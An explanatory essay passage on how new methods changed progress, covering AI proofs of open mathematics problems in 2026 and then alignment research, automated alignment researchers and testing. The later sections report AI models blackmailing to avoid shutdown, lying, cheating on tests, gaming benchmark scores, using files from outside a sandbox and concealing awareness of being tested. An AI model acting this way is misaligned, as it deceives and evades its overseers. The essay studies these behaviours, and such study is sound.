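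The problems were also mostly less famous than those on Wikipedia. A conjecture becomes famous partly because good mathematicians have failed to prove it, whereas some of the 4,000 may never have had more than a few weeks of anyone's attention. But Leech and colleagues also count apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, twice the overall share. At the rate implied by the half-life, mathematicians would have needed more than 30 years to settle as many. Unless the ranking is badly off, the model also succeeded on problems that people had cared about.

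A less obvious difference is that 0.6% is a rate that recurs every year, while 9% came from a single pass through a list. The first pass presumably took the problems that suited the model best. If the same model went through the remaining 3,600 again, it might solve very few, and a forecaster who had projected another 9% would be far too optimistic. A better model could of course solve more. There are figures for several earlier batches:

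| Batch | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumoured) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, including partial progress | 9% |

The August figure of 500 problems tried is a rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account. OpenAI published its ten successes without saying how many problems it had tried, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. The batches also differed in difficulty, and different companies chose them. The table leaves out nine further problems for which the DeepMind team found forgotten solutions in January. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, which mostly shows how much the rate depends on the choice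 of problems. The table is therefore weak evidence about the pace of improvement, but much better evidence that even the strongest of these systems failed on about nine problems in ten.

Together, the results still look like the effect of a shared change in method. Counting only those with a complete Lean proof still gives 4%, more than six times the share that the half-life predicts for a full year. The solved problems also came from many branches of mathematics and were between a few years and 167 years old.

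### Why one method could reach so many problems

Most new methods help with one problem or a small family of problems. Ribet's theorem was of no use outside number theory, and Monte Carlo tree search helped with games. Language models apply to more problems because they aren't specialised. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American, in an interview about a mathematics competition, that the aim was to "develop methods that don’t just work for math". A model that has learned from most of the published literature can also try a tool from a distant field, as happened with the unit distance conjecture. Few specialists in one of the fields involved would have known the other well enough to do this.

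The attempts are also cheap. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Each result took about eleven attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost something like $1,000 to $11,000. A mathematician's monthly salary is of the same order, but few mathematicians would have spent a month on a problem with a 9% chance of success. The Riemann proof took weeks of expert guidance, so the hardest problems may still need much more.

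Generating proofs easily is not much use if they are hard to check. A system that is right one time in eleven produces ten wrong or incomplete proofs for every good one, and a specialist may need weeks to find the mistake in each. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about AI papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Price, who couldn't verify the solutions himself, gave each one to a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for errors, and repeated this until a solution survived. Lean makes the final check reliable, provided that someone has confirmed the statement being proved. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

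Mathematics is unusual in having such a test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems that its model attempted in February, says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By the autumn, Lean could replace experts in checking the argument for many results, but experts still had to review the statement.

### Sempere's test of Laplace's rule

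In 2023, before any of these proofs, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published predictions that could test whether elapsed-time priors work. For *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, he took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, found or estimated the year each was posed, and used Laplace's rule to calculate its chance of being solved. A conjecture that had been open for 50 years, for instance, had a 3/54 chance, or 5.6%, of being solved in the next three. He then ran many simulations to get a range for the total number solved.

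The last two columns show how many solutions a constant hazard rate would predict for the same 206 conjectures:

| Period | Laplace, 90% range | Laplace, 98% range | Half-life of 117 years | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 11.8 | 19.7 |

Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of Laplace's rule if a count fell outside the 99% range. He would then try to repair the rule, perhaps by adding imaginary failures, as Davidson's semi-informative prior does. Laplace's rule predicts clearly more solutions than either constant rate, so the test could in principle distinguish them.

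No count of solved conjectures seems to exist yet. Sempere's page still had none in August 2026, although the three-year period had ended around the turn of the year. Two known successes, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem, are on the Wikipedia list and so are probably among the 206, but a count requires checking all of them. The three-year period ended just before AI's major results, so its count would mainly reflect the old methods. The five-year count, due around the end of 2027, will include two years of AI proofs. A large difference between the two counts would be stronger evidence about the change of method than either count alone.

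The main objection to the test is that Sempere's ranges treat the 206 conjectures as independent, when anything that makes mathematicians better at proofs in general raises the chances of solving all of them. Suppose there had been a 90% chance that mathematics would carry on as before, with each conjecture having a 1% chance of being solved in a year, and a 10% chance of a new method that raised this 1% to 10%. The expected number of solutions in three years would be about 11, in the middle of Sempere's range, but the actual number would nearly always be close to either 6 or 56. A count of 56 would seem to refute Laplace's rule, even though the rule would have missed only one event, the arrival of the method. The test therefore amounts to little more than one observation of whether a shared change happened, and it gives little idea of how often to expect such changes.

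The results of 2026 support the objection, because one solution often led to another. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also settled two other conjectures. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Alpöge recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method in an argument that OpenAI had published, then applied the method to the Riemann hypothesis. Treating each of these results as separate evidence for a higher hazard rate would count some of the evidence twice.

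The test is still worth finishing. If the count at five years is within Laplace's range despite what happened in 2026, that would suggest the famous proofs had little bearing on the typical old conjecture. This seems unlikely, but nobody has checked.

### Where an answer needs a laboratory or a clinic

AI has also sped up the search for candidates in biology, but there the candidates have to be tested in experiments, which takes time. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins meant to attach to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. That is close to the 9% success rate on the October mathematics problems, and in both cases the low rate was tolerable because many attempts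 could be made cheaply.

Protein design differs from mathematics in how results are tested. A laboratory has to make each protein and measure whether it binds, because no program can yet predict this reliably. A protein that binds to its target may also bind to other things, break down in the body or have no effect on the disease, and finding out takes further experiments. A completed proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true. AlphaFold had a similar advantage to mathematics, since researchers could score its predictions against structures that laboratories had already measured.

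Drugs take even longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company says it had a candidate molecule by early 2021, about 18 months after choosing a biological target. An early trial with 71 patients over 12 weeks was too small and too short to establish that the benefit lasts or to reveal rarer side effects. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large comparison that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

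More computing power would do little to shorten that trial, because the researchers have to watch how patients' lungs change over time. If approval comes in about 2030, the project will have taken more than ten years, including a year and a half for the design. If AI had produced the molecule in an afternoon, the project would have been only about a seventh shorter.

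## Alignment research: what deep learning and AI assistance have changed so far

A forecaster might count two changes of method in alignment research. Deep learning let systems learn goals from examples and human judgements instead of relying on goals programmers wrote by hand, which greatly reduced one old difficulty, that of specifying goals. More recently, AI systems have started to do alignment research themselves. Progress towards a solution from these changes is harder to judge than progress in Go or mathematics, because nobody can directly test whether an AI system more capable than its testers will behave as they intend.

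### The trouble with writing down a goal

Early writers on the risks of advanced AI often imagined a machine that pursued exactly the objective its programmers had written. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a wish to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building. A device that granted only that wish might throw her from the building. Adding that she must survive doesn't fix the problem, because she could survive with terrible burns. Each added condition still leaves out something else you care about.

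The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, concluded in its 2017 technical agenda that it is "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks (quoted in Matthew Barnett, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023). MIRI proposed that the machine should learn them instead, much as a program can learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write a rule that picks out pictures of them.

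### How training from preferences works

Also in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these judgements were enough, and nobody had to define a backflip. The usual version of this method for language models has five steps.

1. **Predict text.** The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. To do this well, it has to pick up a good deal about what people want, fear and consider rude.
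2. **Imitate good answers.** People write sample answers to some thousands of requests, and the model learns to produce similar ones.
3. **Compare answers.** The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
4. **Learn a score.** A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a number r. Training adjusts these numbers so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is **1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
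5. **Train on the score.** The model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It maximises the average of **r − β·log(p/p₀)**, where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets how heavily to penalise a change. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people have judged.

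This made it much easier to get a machine to act on ordinary human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had only learned to predict text. The smaller model probably got most of the relevant knowledge from text and learned from the human judgements how to apply it. Companies now also train models on written principles, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that such principles can guide a model only if it already understands words like "harmless".

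However, the reward model only approximates what people want. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, and the system trained on those scores learns to flatter. Because the reward model is a neural network, training can also find answers that it scores far too highly, much as attackers find pictures that fool an image classifier. A learned score approximates human wishes much better than any formula a programmer could write, but the system is still trained to maximize that approximation.

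### Whether understanding values was ever the hard part

Barnett's essay started a long argument about how much this progress should change views of alignment. He separates the task of producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the task of making an AI act on those judgements. He argues that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to completing the first. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, the answer is usually sensible.

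Barnett's argument relies on GPT-4 giving its judgement openly. A system might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, and nobody could then use its knowledge to define a goal. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to have trouble understanding them.

Yudkowsky replied in a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that the essay is about how complicated human values are, which matters because those values are what one would have to get an AI to want. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has said that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. If he is right, even a perfect judge of outcomes would leave most of the problem unsolved, because nobody would know how to build a system that reliably pursued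 what the judge approved of.

On the historical question, the documents mostly support Barnett. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Rob Bensinger, a colleague, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early. But MIRI's 2017 agenda also warned that understanding would not be enough. People know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. MIRI's writers had therefore listed both difficulties, but their relative size is still disputed. The near-solution of specifying values should raise a forecast a lot if that was half of the problem, but hardly at all if it was a tenth.

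The evidence on the other task, making a model act on what it understands, has been mixed. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team with the four-year deadline and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes about recent setbacks in *Alignment is not solved*. Around 2025, companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in the last step above, and several of the resulting models behaved worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of the period were willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

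Scores then improved quickly. Anthropic added a modest amount of training data aimed at blackmail and related behaviour, and Leike reports that the rate has been close to zero in every model since Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Successive Claude models also did better in broader audits between May and November 2025. If simple measures can correct this much misbehaviour, getting models to act on human values looks easier than Soares's remark suggests. Leike cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read what the models produce and see when something is wrong, which they can't count on with superhuman systems.

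### Nine copies of Claude on one research problem

Few people do alignment research, and they can run only so many experiments. To find out whether AI could take over some of the work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an open problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic, April 2026).

The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than themselves. Both models had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak one had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the strong one had 4 billion. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

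**PGR = (student's score − teacher's score)/(best possible score − teacher's score)**

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Suppose that the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. If training on the teacher's flawed labels brings the strong model to 75%, it has gained 15 of the 20 possible points, so the PGR is 0.75.

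Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but a few seemed alien to them. One of these was to train on only the half of the examples where the weak teacher's label best matched how the strong model groups replies. If all but one of the replies in a group have the same label, the teacher probably mislabeled the exception. This idea alone reached 0.75.

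The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage over people. The agents had 800 hours to invent methods, while the two researchers had a week and tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so their final score partly reflects selection among many attempts. They found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as exploiting accidental patterns in the data. The researchers had predicted none of these, and blocking one often led the agents to another.

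The more important test was whether the ideas worked elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new data on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, small enough to be due to chance.

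The method depends on Sonnet 4's own opinions, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew these out poorly. That may be right, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. An idea that scores almost perfectly on a small model could therefore be of little use on a large one.

### Ten alignment failures and a larger test

A follow-up in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical task and tested the results more thoroughly. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each team worked on one kind for up to 48 hours. Each method a team proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip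 and couldn't simply copy the behaviour of a better model.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a model that improves from 40% to 91% has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, so an agent had little to gain from doing well on just one.

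According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another over several conversational turns and a judge model grades the behaviour.

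The methods carried over better than those of the April experiment, probably because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human proposals. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one, so most of the difference in averages comes from the weaker human ideas.

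The contest still wasn't equal, because the agents saw their scores and tried again, up to about 150 times, while the people submitted an idea and never learned its score. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the search would be worthwhile even if each agent were much worse than a person.

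The agents introduced few new kinds of methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference. The agents made it possible to try many more variations, which is closer to a large increase in research effort than to a new theory.

The side effects are also less certain than the headline result. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

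### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The last part of the August study came closest to what companies hope to do. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had been through only a small part of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full training.

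Getting so close with so little data is impressive. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, whereas Anthropic's full training presumably had many other purposes. Training aimed only at that score may nearly match broader training on it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would persist through further reinforcement learning, during which several earlier models had learned bad behaviours.

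### The case for starting with what can be measured

Researchers can test a Go program by whether it wins, a predicted protein structure against the measured structures in CASP, and a formal proof with Lean. Alignment researchers have only partial tests, and they have to judge what the results imply for systems and situations they can't safely try out.

Joe Carlsmith thinks that this is a serious obstacle but not a fatal one. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

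- **"Number-go-up" work** tries to improve a clear numerical measure. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this.
- **Normal science** includes experiments that others can repeat and predictions that they can test. Carlsmith also puts mathematics here because its methods of checking are so strong.
- **Conceptual research** offers neither experiments nor proofs, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. Philosophy is the standard example, and its record of reaching agreement is poor.

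Some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what evidence would show that a superhuman system is safe, but a lot of it is experimental. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. Thousands of automated experimenters could then improve the tools for judging the conceptual work. For example, they could study how models behave on tasks that nobody can grade, or look for signs that a model is secretly working against its developers.

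The aim is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that this is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI, and then use it to reach superintelligence much faster. He adds that the plan could fail if people can't evaluate the AI's research, if the AI sabotages it, or if companies don't allow enough time and money.

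Leike has a similar plan and is more optimistic. He thinks researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak supervision and automated audits for finished models. Human researchers could also read the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it would be in their own field. Leike expects such a system to emerge through many small improvements, so developers could adjust their safeguards along the way. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and others fear there won't be enough time for this.

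Both experiments support the part of this argument that concerns measurable work. Agents made rapid progress once somebody had defined a score, and in August their methods passed tests they hadn't trained for. Neither experiment tested conceptual research or the choice of what to measure. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is moving to designing good tests, which is among the hardest things for people to evaluate. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025.

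### Research that is wrong but looks right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people would notice if automated research went wrong. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he describes the route to disaster he considers most likely. A company asks an early, roughly human-level AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI unintentionally produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't build a superintelligence to test the answer without risking catastrophe, so it believes the answer and goes ahead.

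An AI that solves old problems in physics and biology may still produce alignment research that people shouldn't trust. A commenter in the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* expects the same systems to make real breakthroughs where people can check the work and produce slop where they can't. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so when evaluators make predictable mistakes, an answer that exploits those mistakes can score higher than a correct one.

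The AI proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence about alignment than they may seem. They show what these systems can do when a computer rejects every invalid step, and most alignment research has no comparable check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, develop this worry in more detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They worry about the final judgement on whether a new model is safe to deploy. People have to combine many pieces of evidence to make that judgement, and they may do so badly even if every piece is sound.

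Suppose, for illustration, a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five fail together because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. Adding more tests that rely on the same assumption wouldn't bring it below 5%.

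Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such errors harder to catch. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. They may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For instance, an agent might put a word like "scheming" in the file name of a test, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

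Science usually survives bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether before finding out that it didn't. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system. The risk also grows if each generation of AI vouches for the next. With a 5% chance of a serious unnoticed mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in ten steps is about 40%.

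A reply to Carlsmith in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that if a company misjudges how capable its model is, it will find out from its revenue and can try again, but it may not get that chance if it misjudges the model's alignment.

The experiments offer some evidence on both sides. The method that did almost nothing for Sonnet 4 fits Wentworth's description of a result that looks good but doesn't hold up. But Wen and colleagues found this just by trying the method on a larger model, and the August study tested for the same problem systematically. Slop seems manageable for systems that people can still test safely. Wentworth's argument is about the first system that would be too dangerous to test this way, and neither study could address that.

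The August study also had a mild version of the shared blind spots that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, another copy approved its code, and a third searched the records afterwards for cheating. The search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly agents re-running the same method to get a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this is most of the cheating, because the model still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning. But the 2.4% counts only the cheating that Opus 4.8 detected in the work of its own copies, and the true rate could be higher.

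### Test scores when models suspect a test

The latest test results are less encouraging than they look once one considers how the models interpreted the tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment in which a model is supposed to stay. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. By this measure alone, the behaviour became more than ten times rarer.

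The following month, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its own alignment tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This makes it hard to tell how the model would behave when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose, for illustration, that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox. If suspicion made no difference, the model would misuse outside files in 3.1% of the scenarios in which it suspected nothing. If all the misuse came from those scenarios, which would make up 4% of the total, the rate there would be 3.1/4, or 78%. The overall score of 3.1% is consistent with both rates.

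The second possibility is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that it is true of Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it or acting differently because of it. Mythos 5.2 may also suspect tests during ordinary use, in which case its good behaviour might carry over. Another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, voiced suspicion less often and did about equally well in the sandbox, at 3.3%, which is some reason to think the improvement is at least partly real.

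A model's statements are an unreliable guide to whether it suspects it is being tested, though. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Experiments on other models have found that suspicion can change behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes work in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Leike saw a more reassuring result at Anthropic. When his colleagues removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the finished model was both less suspicious and better behaved. He concluded that awareness had played a fairly minor part in the progress of 2025. That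 may have been right at the time, but it can't settle the question for a model that considers in nearly every evaluation whether it is being tested.

CASP's organisers could make their test fair by hiding the answers from the teams, but alignment testers have to hide the test itself from the model, which is likely to get harder as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention, and to see what happens when they suppress it.

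A bad result on an alignment test is easier to interpret than a good one, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test would probably behave no better without that suspicion. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The tests could therefore still detect a problem serious enough to stop a release. The decision also suggests that new models aren't automatically better aligned than their predecessors, even at a company with years of experience in preference training.
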